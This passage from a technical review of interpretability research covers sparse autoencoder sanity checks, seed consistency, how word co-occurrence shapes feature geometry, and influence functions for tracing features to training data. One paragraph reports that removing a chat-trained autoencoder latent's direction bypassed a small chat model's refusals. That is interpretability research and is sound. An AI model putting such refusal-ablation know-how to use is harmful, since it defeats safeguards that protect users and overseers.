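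Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models, but in the random models it tended to be lower and showed no such rise. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its latents responded to unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. High entropy with a good description is a better sign, and the trained model had latents with both. In the random models, latents that responded to many tokens generally had poor descriptions.

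Entropy doesn't capture everything a model learns. A latent that fires on "trainers" only when the word means shoes would have an entropy of 0, even though the network must use context to distinguish that sense from the others.

The benefit of training is clearer in board games. According to Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from models with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself makes meaningful features easier for an autoencoder to find. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and meaningful on its own, while a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, depends on where several pieces stand and may not be rare. A random network is therefore a stronger baseline for concepts tied to particular words than for concepts that depend on combinations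 of inputs.

Agreement between two trained models doesn't rule out that their shared features reflect the text rather than the models. Lan and colleagues paired latents from different models whose activity rose and fell together, then measured how similarly the two dictionaries arranged the paired latents. For middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the similarity score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. But both models processed the same text, and Lan and colleagues kept only pairs that shared a keyword among the tokens that activated them most. Two networks that only passed on the structure of the text might also score higher than random pairings.

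### Recovering known features

Researchers can use random networks to test what the model contributes, and they can test the autoencoder on artificial activations made from features they already know. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They sized the autoencoders to match the data, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time.

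They tested four autoencoder designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. A feature counts as recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

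| How often the features occur | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 99.9% | Almost none |
| A few often, most rarely | 43% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine similarity above 0.8, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

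In the setting with unequal frequencies, which is closer to language, the probability of a feature ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. An autoencoder can do this well on reconstruction and this badly on feature recovery because the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity in this distribution. A dictionary that covers those features and roughly approximates the rest will have a good reconstruction score.

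This experiment is also relevant to the frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries. The artificial data contain all 3,200 features by construction, and no language model is involved, so the loss of rare features can only come from the autoencoder.

The artificial features occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

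### Autoencoders with random parts

For a real model nobody has a list of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues instead prevented parts of the autoencoder from learning and checked how much its scores fell. They made three handicapped versions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, every latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder and the offsets learn.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
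- In the *frozen encoder*, random weights determine which activations a latent responds to, and only its threshold and direction learn.

They trained these on activations from Gemma 2 2B. The results below are for BatchTopK at a middle layer, with an average of 160 active latents. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best latent for a concept; guessing gives 0.5. "Editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

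| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 on auto-interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Some of its latents had descriptions as abstract as any in an ordinary dictionary. TopK showed the same pattern on real activations, so its advantage on artificial data did not carry over to them.

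Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped versions match trained autoencoders and that good results on the usual measures don't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The second claim is better supported. No single handicapped version equals the trained one on every measure. Among the handicapped versions, the frozen decoder scores best on probing and the soft-frozen one scores best on editing. Across two models and several layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version was run only three times, so the remaining comparisons don't establish that the versions are equal.

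The editing score is also hard to interpret. It averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than that. At a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the scores there are little use for comparing them.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction $d$ with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $d_0$ can be written as

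$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $d_0$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so a latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has essentially no chance of landing within 0.8 of a given feature, which is correct, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for many tests. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows about 0.31, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

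The success of these versions shows that a large dictionary can score well on a concept even when no latent points closely along the model's direction for it. It doesn't show that Gemma lacks these concepts, because all of the versions ran on a trained model.

### Different seeds, different latents

A random seed sets an autoencoder's starting weights. If the autoencoder's latents were the model's own features, changing the seed should change only their order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in the seed. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7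 in both pairings.

Only 30% of latents were shared between separately trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for Pythia-160M with about 33,000 latents. Training more autoencoders increased the overlap slowly. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. The shared proportion was smaller for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

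Many of the unshared latents had poor descriptions, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher with an inventory of legal terms could find a one-to-one match in the dictionary trained with the first seed but not in the one trained with the second.

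Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that well-chosen autoencoders can be much more consistent. They measure the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of two dictionaries with $F$ latents each:

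$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \frac{|d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

On Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between paired latents from two dictionaries. This average does not measure the share of latents that the dictionaries have in common. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7, but if half were at 0.95 and half at 0.65, the average would still be 0.80 and only half would pass.

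Song and colleagues report that 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so the choice of measure doesn't explain all of the improvement. But they used a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose and picked the settings that gave the most consistent results. They also found TopK autoencoders among the most stable, while Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty.

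Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose that no two different sets of latent values with at most $k$ active latents produce the same activation. Then, given perfect reconstruction and suitable data, any two such dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

$$n = k \binom{F}{k}^2$$

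examples. With 16,384 latents and 32 active at a time, that is about $10^{200}$ examples, far more than any corpus could supply. Much less data can be enough in practice. In a test with 16 true features and 3 active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but TopK recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97 from 50,000.

Latents that differ between training runs can still match true features. When Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 latents for 80 true features, the average similarity to the true features was 0.95, while the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run could cover the same features in a different but valid way.

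Rare latents are the least consistent between training runs. On Pythia-160M, latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active ones. A match to a rare concept should therefore be checked with more than one seed. Even perfect consistency would not show that a feature belongs to the model, because autoencoders trained on a network with random weights could learn a latent for the word "trainers" with every seed.

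### The autoencoder's own training text

An autoencoder can also miss a feature that the model has. Researchers can find a direction for refusal in chat models by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction makes a model less likely to refuse. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether autoencoders would find the refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one autoencoder on 400 million tokens from the Pile, a general text corpus, and another on 400 million tokens of conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 latents.

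A single latent from the chat dictionary approximated the refusal direction at least as well as 32 latents from the Pile dictionary combined. The most relevant chat latents were active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The closest Pile latent responded more broadly to mentions of harm, including words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Removing the best chat latent's direction bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for its dictionary to learn a latent for them, which fits the frequency threshold.

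They then repeated the experiment on the base model, the version of Qwen before its chat training. An autoencoder trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this feature, the choice of text mattered more than whether the model had received chat training. A comparison of two models could therefore easily go wrong if their autoencoders were trained on different text. The result doesn't show that the feature came from the text alone, because the base model may already have represented harmful requests. The study also covers only one small model, with one autoencoder for each combination of model and text, so some of the difference could come from the random seed.

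If unfamiliar text produces latents that don't belong to the model, training on the model's own text might avoid them. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on text that models generated from only a beginning-of-text marker. For Pythia 2.8B, two autoencoders trained on this text from different seeds shared 29% of their latents, compared with 13–22% for those trained on three collections of instructions, which the model had not been trained to follow. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text led to clearly more shared latents than only one of the three collections.

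The model's own text lost this advantage when compared with ordinary web text. In all five models that Cho and colleagues compared, it gave less agreement between seeds than the Pile did, and in four of the five it also gave less than FineWeb, another web corpus. They suggest that web text is familiar to these models and more varied than what the models write unprompted.

They also counted "fake features", meaning latents that are often active on random sequences of tokens. Autoencoders trained on the model's own text had fewer of these in five of seven models. Such latents are suspicious, but a latent that is inactive on random tokens could still reflect the structure of ordinary text. A model's own writing is sparse in the same way as the text it learned from, so this method cannot replace a comparison with a random network.

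### What a match must survive

A researcher who finds a latent for a concept can repeat the search on a random version of the same model, with the same text, labels and dictionary size. This baseline is stricter than the untrained autoencoder that Klotz and colleagues used, because here the autoencoder is trained. Suppose that 1,000 tokens in a sample refer to sports shoes. Of these, 500 are the word "trainers", which also appears 400 times with other meanings.

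| Best latent found | Active tokens | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network: any "trainers" | 900 | 500 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Trained network: sports shoes | 950 | 850 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The difference of 0.34 is evidence that training contributed to the match. The F1 of 0.87 alone is not enough, because if the concept were simply the word "trainers", both networks could have a latent with the maximum F1 of 1.

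Running the same search on an autoencoder with frozen parts shows how much of the score comes from having tens of thousands of latents to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three handicapped versions with the same data and settings, using several seeds, and comparing each measure separately. For an inventory, the researcher should check whether the concept has a good match with every seed, even if the match differs, since different latents or groups of latents may cover the concept equally well. If there is no match, the researcher should add more text that contains the concept before concluding that the model lacks it, as the refusal experiment shows.

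A match should also hold when the wording changes but the concept does not. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compares the latents active on a noun with and without adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should stay active. But the paper reports a substantial mismatch between the change in meaning that people perceive and the change in which latents are active. A latent that matches "shovel" in a list of isolated words may therefore not match it in ordinary sentences.

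These checks can connect a latent to what the model learned, but not to how the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the latent and observe the output. They can usefully compare the result with a frozen autoencoder, but not with a random network, whose predictions are poor whatever they change. Setting the sports-shoe latent to zero should make the model less likely to continue a sentence about trainers with a shoe size, without changing how it continues sentences about tennis coaches. It should also do this better than zeroing the best latent from a frozen autoencoder.

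## How word co-occurrence shapes the arrangement of features

Matching latents to concepts one at a time misses how the features are arranged. In several language models, the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, and no entry in a concept inventory corresponds to that circle. In recent theory, such shapes arise from how often pairs of words appear near each other in the corpus.

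### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts of word pairs mostly reflect how common the words are. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability of word $i$, and $P(i,j)$ is the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$. PMI is zero if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they appear together more often.

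In this invented corpus, four words are equally common, and chance would give every pair a count of 100.

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 192 | 128 | 48 | 32 |
| queen | 128 | 192 | 32 | 48 |
| man | 48 | 32 | 192 | 128 |
| woman | 32 | 48 | 128 | 192 |

The PMI of "king" and "queen" is $\log 1.28 = 0.25$, and that of "king" and "woman" is $\log 0.32 = -1.14$. Factoring the PMI table means finding a short vector for each word so that multiplying two words' vectors (their dot product) gives roughly their PMI. Once the table's average of −0.24 has been subtracted, two numbers per word reproduce it exactly:

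- king: (0.83, 0.45)
- queen: (0.83, −0.45)
- man: (−0.83, 0.45)
- woman: (−0.83, −0.45)

The first number separates royalty from commoners and the second separates male from female, although the table contains no such labels. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (0.83, −0.45), the vector for "queen".

The example follows a model from *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025). In the model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, and each attribute multiplies the chance of two words appearing together by its own factor. In the table, the count is multiplied by 1.6 if two words share royal status and by 0.4 if they differ in it. For gender, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. The logarithm turns these products into sums, so each attribute gets its own direction and analogies hold exactly. On Wikipedia, vectors made from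 PMI solved a standard set of 19,544 analogies better than vectors made from the ratios without the logarithm. These PMI vectors did almost as well after the researchers erased the co-occurrences of the pairs being tested, such as "king" with "queen".

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec, an early method that learns word vectors by predicting nearby words, implicitly does something close to factoring a PMI table. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this line of work to language models that predict the next token, which don't factor such a table explicitly. It argues that concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

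### Why months form a circle

Months have no yes-or-no attributes that would put them in order. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the PMI of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March would then have the same PMI as June and August, or December and February.

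Under this assumption, moving every month forward by one leaves the table unchanged. Sine and cosine waves suit such a table because a shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine waves of the same frequency. Karkada and colleagues prove that the principal components of the word vectors are therefore waves.

An example that uses only every second month is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the PMI is 1.0 for a month with itself, 0.4 for months two apart, −0.2 for months four apart and −0.4 for months six apart.

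| Month | PMI with February | Cosine wave | Sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| April | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| June | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| August | −0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| October | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| December | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.87 |

Multiplying February's PMI values by the cosine wave, entry by entry, and adding the results gives

$$1.0 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 2.0$$

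This is twice the wave's value for February. The same calculation with April's PMI values gives 1.0, also twice the wave's value. The calculation doubles the wave's value for every month, so the wave is a component of the table with strength 2. The sine wave has the same strength. Plotting each month by its cosine and sine values puts all six on a circle in calendar order.

The table also contains two waves that complete two cycles a year, each with strength 0.4, and one that alternates from month to month, with strength 0.2. The circle therefore accounts for 4.0 of the total strength of 5.0, or 80% of the variation between months. Slow waves dominate because PMI falls gradually with distance. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that this fall is roughly exponential. If $\sigma$ is the distance over which it happens, with the year scaled to length 2, the wave with $n$ cycles a year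 has an amplitude proportional to

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}}$$

The faster waves also explain why the circle isn't flat. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) examined how the language model Mistral 7B represents months. The months form a ring when plotted in two dimensions, but in three dimensions the ring bends up and down like the edge of a saddle. A wave with two cycles a year would produce this shape.

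Their own theory starts from the model's activations instead of word counts. It assumes that the similarity of two nearby activations depends only on the distance between the concepts they represent. It predicts that distances along the curve formed by the activations are proportional to distances between the concepts. In GPT-2 small, the order of twentieth-century years along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order.

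### Tests on text and language models

Karkada and colleagues tested their predictions on word vectors from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on activations from Gemma 2 2B. The months followed the predicted loop in both. Historical years, which don't repeat, followed a predicted open curve. In the Wikipedia vectors, this curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the same few years that how often two years appear together no longer depends only on the time between them. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves well but usually not their absolute sizes.

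In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the fit for months in a smaller Wikipedia sample. Distance alone explained 87% of the variation in a close approximation to PMI. The predicted and actual positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month names.

The theory also extends to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, the co-occurrence of two chords stays roughly the same when both chords move up or down in pitch or when both are inverted. The circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords in music theory, follows from this symmetry, and the theory predicts the positions of the 24 major and minor chords with an average similarity of 0.98.

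If how often two stars or constellations are mentioned together depends only on the angle between them, their features should form a sphere. Mistral Large 2 has such a sphere for 188 objects, and its average similarity to their true positions in the sky is 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled positions. Vectors made from four stargazing guides scored 0.55, compared with 0.22 when shuffled. In simulations, these vectors needed 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind to match the model's score.

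Storan and colleagues chose these four guides from 24 astronomy books because their word counts correlated with positions in the sky. The guides therefore show that this correlation exists in some text, but not that it exists in most writing about stars. In the Wikipedia sample, which is 130 times larger, the correlation was only 0.01. No one counted co-occurrences in Mistral's own training data.

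### A circle without the month pairs

As a stronger test, Karkada and colleagues removed the evidence that seems to produce the circle. They set the PMI between all pairs of months to zero and factored the Wikipedia table again, keeping 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" does the opposite. In their explanation, each word $i$ has a preferred time of year $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is

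$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and falls as $t$ moves away from $t_i$. If two words are independent once the time of year is known, their PMI depends only on the distance between their preferred times. Hundreds of seasonal words then contain the same cycle, and erasing 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes the result. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not put the months in order.

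A circle of months can therefore be recovered from the data even if it is never named there. Standard algebra recovers the order of the months from the altered table, although that table has no information about which months occur together. Finding the same circle in a language model is not evidence that the model invented it.

### Correlated features in shared space

Co-occurrence also affects how features overlap under superposition. In the earlier example, two features that share one number cancel whenever both are present. This does little harm if the features rarely occur together, but more if they often do, as with words such as "December" and "Christmas".

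Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this case with a small autoencoder. Its input is a list of 10,000 words, each marked 1 if it appears in a passage of Wikipedia and 0 if not. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it has to squeeze the list into fewer numbers, giving each word $i$ a direction $w_i$, and then rebuild it:

$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

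The interference from other words is the sum of their contributions. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, "December" adds to the evidence for "Christmas". When a passage lists all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel, so the autoencoder doesn't wrongly reconstruct "Christmas" as present. In 81% of test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words made the reconstruction of "Beatles" more accurate than it would be from that word alone.

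Prieto and colleagues predicted that this sharing would be strongest when there are few dimensions for the number of words or when training penalises large weights. Giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 requires a total squared weight of 10,000, while projecting them all onto 1,000 shared dimensions requires 1,000. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle that matched their correlations in the text. In larger autoencoders trained on the same data, the months moved towards separate, perpendicular directions and the circle faded, while Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer. These experiments used real text but not a language model.

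Correlations in the data also make arrangements more repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between six classes in two dimensions across training runs. The correlation between runs was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.92 when correlations linked all of them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this kind of overlap structural interference, as opposed to incidental interference, and points out that extracting features as separate vectors loses the relationships between them. A dictionary with one latent for each month could therefore cover every month without revealing that the months are arranged in a circle.

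### Retraining on altered text

To test whether co-occurrence causes a structure in a language model, researchers have to change the training text. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for the numbers 0 to 999. Models' vectors for these numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers (the usual architecture for language models) on 10 billion tokens of web text, which they altered in different ways. They then tested how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

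| Change to the training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Only one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers swapped with those from another sequence | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The repeating patterns remained after every change, even the last, which removed all information about which numbers occur with which words. The patterns can therefore come from frequency alone, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Finding such a pattern in both a corpus and a model is weak evidence that the model learned anything useful about numbers. The probe scores are better evidence, and they show that co-occurrence matters.

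However, the result doesn't depend only on the text. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored near chance on the unaltered text, even though its repeating patterns were stronger. On the same text, vectors from a version of PMI scored 27.1 and word2vec scored 29.3, far below the transformer's 85.4.

### How much of a map is in the counts

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that linear probes can read the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2's activations, and called these "the basic ingredients of a world model". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same kind of probe on static vectors, which don't change with context. Some were averages of the vectors for the words in a name. Others each represented a Wikipedia entry and were learned from the words around links to it and from its links to other entries. A probe's $R^2$ is the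 share of variance it explains.

| Vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error for places | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of words in the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia entry | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Static vectors recover much of the geography, although the vectors for Wikipedia entries have an advantage because they already distinguish places that share a name. A high $R^2$ also doesn't require a detailed map, since placing every town at the average location of its country gives 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out while fitting the probe, the probe's predictions for places there were worse than guessing their average location, whichever kind of vector it used. Llama-2 is much more precise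 on continents included in the fitting, but this comparison can't show whether that is because of richer word associations or something else.

### Context and calculation

A table of word pairs has only one row for "May", so it mixes the month with the verb. In word vectors, this pulls May away from the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues found the same distortion in Gemma 2 2B when they gave it the word alone, but it faded from layer to layer when they used the prompt "The month of the year is May". Their theory describes fixed word vectors and doesn't explain how the model uses context to correct them. Storan and colleagues add that many groups of words lack the symmetry that months have.

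Even where co-occurrence counts contain a shape, they may not explain why a deep network learns it. A network trained on connections between pairs of items could give the items arbitrary vectors and memorise each connection separately. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that transformers instead learn vectors that reflect the overall structure of the connections, and that no obvious pressure from the architecture, optimisation or supervision explains this.

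Shapes can also arise when a task requires a calculation. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of large US cities to answer questions such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so how often cities co-occurred carried no geographic information. A linear probe still predicted the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Removing the directions for the coordinates cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only those directions left it at 93%. Circular features that models use for arithmetic can arise in a similar way.

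An analyst could not have predicted this map from PMI, but could still recover it from the training data. The answers state which cities lie north or west of others, and enough of these comparisons determine the cities' relative positions.

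## How a feature is traced to the training examples that produced it

The network that learned a map of US cities must have got it from the comparisons in its training data, because it had no other data. A language model learns from a vast number of passages, so it is much harder to tell which ones produced a particular feature. Researchers often start with the passages that activate the feature most strongly. These show what the feature responds to, but they may have had little to do with how it formed.

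### Text that activates a feature and text that causes it

A passage can activate a feature, meaning that the feature has a high value when the model reads the passage, without having helped to cause it. A passage helped to cause a feature if, without that passage in training, the model would have formed the feature later, more weakly or not at all. For example, a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge written after Claude 3 Sonnet was trained would probably activate the model's feature for the bridge, although the model cannot have learned anything from it. Even a sentence in the training data may have come so late that the feature had already formed.

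A passage could also help cause a feature without activating it. Later layers use the output of earlier ones, so text that improves an early layer may help a feature form in a later one.

Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, a search tool that finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training corpus. A match may mean the model memorised a sentence, but it doesn't establish that the sentence caused the output, because OLMoTrace doesn't measure how training on that sentence changed the model.

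### Influence functions

The most direct way to test whether a training example produced a feature is to remove the example, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for every example in a corpus of a million would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from a single trained model, without retraining.

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $L(z, \theta)$ its loss on a training example $z$. Suppose that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss. If $z$ now counts slightly more, by an amount $\varepsilon$, the best parameters shift by some $\Delta\theta$. The slope of the loss must be zero at the new minimum, which for small $\varepsilon$ means that

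$$H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z, \theta) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

The influence of $z$ on any property $f$ of the model is the resulting change in $f$ per unit of extra weight:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, f) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

- $f$ is a number that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the loss on a test question or the strength of a feature on a chosen text.
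- $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average loss curves. Its inverse makes the parameters move far in directions where the loss is flat and only a little where it is steep.
- $\nabla f(\theta)$ describes how $f$ changes with each parameter.

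A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight would raise $f$.

The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter that predicts the same number for every example. If the examples are 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is their mean, 3. The curvature is 1, so the influence of the 6 on the prediction is 3. Adding a second 6 amounts to an extra weight of 1/4, so the estimated rise in the prediction is 0.75, while the actual rise is 0.6. Deleting the 6 gives an estimated fall of 0.75, while the actual fall is 1. The estimates have the right direction but the wrong size because one example is a large share of four, far larger than its share of a corpus of millions.

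Dividing by curvature can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 4 along one parameter and 0.5 along another, and $f$ rises equally with both. Example A pushes only the first parameter, with strength 2, and example B pushes only the second, with strength 1. Their influences are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.5 = 2, so B has more influence even though A pushes harder.

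The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 200 trillion entries for a model with 14 million parameters. Barez and colleagues add that the Hessian often has no usable inverse, and that real training rarely ends exactly at a minimum. Researchers therefore replace it with the simpler generalised Gauss–Newton matrix and add a small constant to the diagonal so that an inverse always exists. The score then estimates how the model would change if $z$ counted more while the model's other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their present values. This is not quite the same as the effect of retraining from the start.

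The simpler matrix is still too large to store, so EK-FAC approximates each layer's curvature separately. It uses two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale along the main directions. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, the two matrices together have about 33,000 entries instead of 268 million.

An influence score also describes the model at only one point in training, so a score computed on the finished model may be a poor measure of what formed a feature early on. A related method, TracIn, compares the gradients of the training example and the test example at several checkpoints and adds up the results.

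### Tracing an attention head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied influence functions to individual parts of a model, then retrained the model to test the results. Most of their work concerns attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One kind, the induction head, continues repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the head raises the probability that "B" comes next.

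Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a unit and find out when it forms. In Pythia-14M, the strongest induction head forms between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.
2. Define a score for the unit. For an induction head, they feed the model random tokens in repeating sequences and measure how strongly the head's output favours the correct next token. Random tokens ensure that the score reflects copying rather than familiar phrases.
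3. Compute the influence of each training example on this score, using only the unit's own parameters, $\theta_u$:

$$\mathcal{I}_u(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_u} f^\top H_{\theta_u}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_u} L(z, \theta)$$

4. Train the model again, either deleting the examples with the highest influence or repeating them. Do the same with random examples for comparison.

Restricting the calculation to one head takes much less compute, but leaves out indirect effects. An induction head can depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Training text may improve the induction head by improving that earlier head, and the score does not include this effect.

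The experiments used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Chen and colleagues ranked between 0.7 and 1.2 million examples from the period in which each head formed, then deleted or repeated up to about 10% of them, except that one experiment on the largest model repeated 12%. Deleting the highest-ranked examples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads appear sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect.

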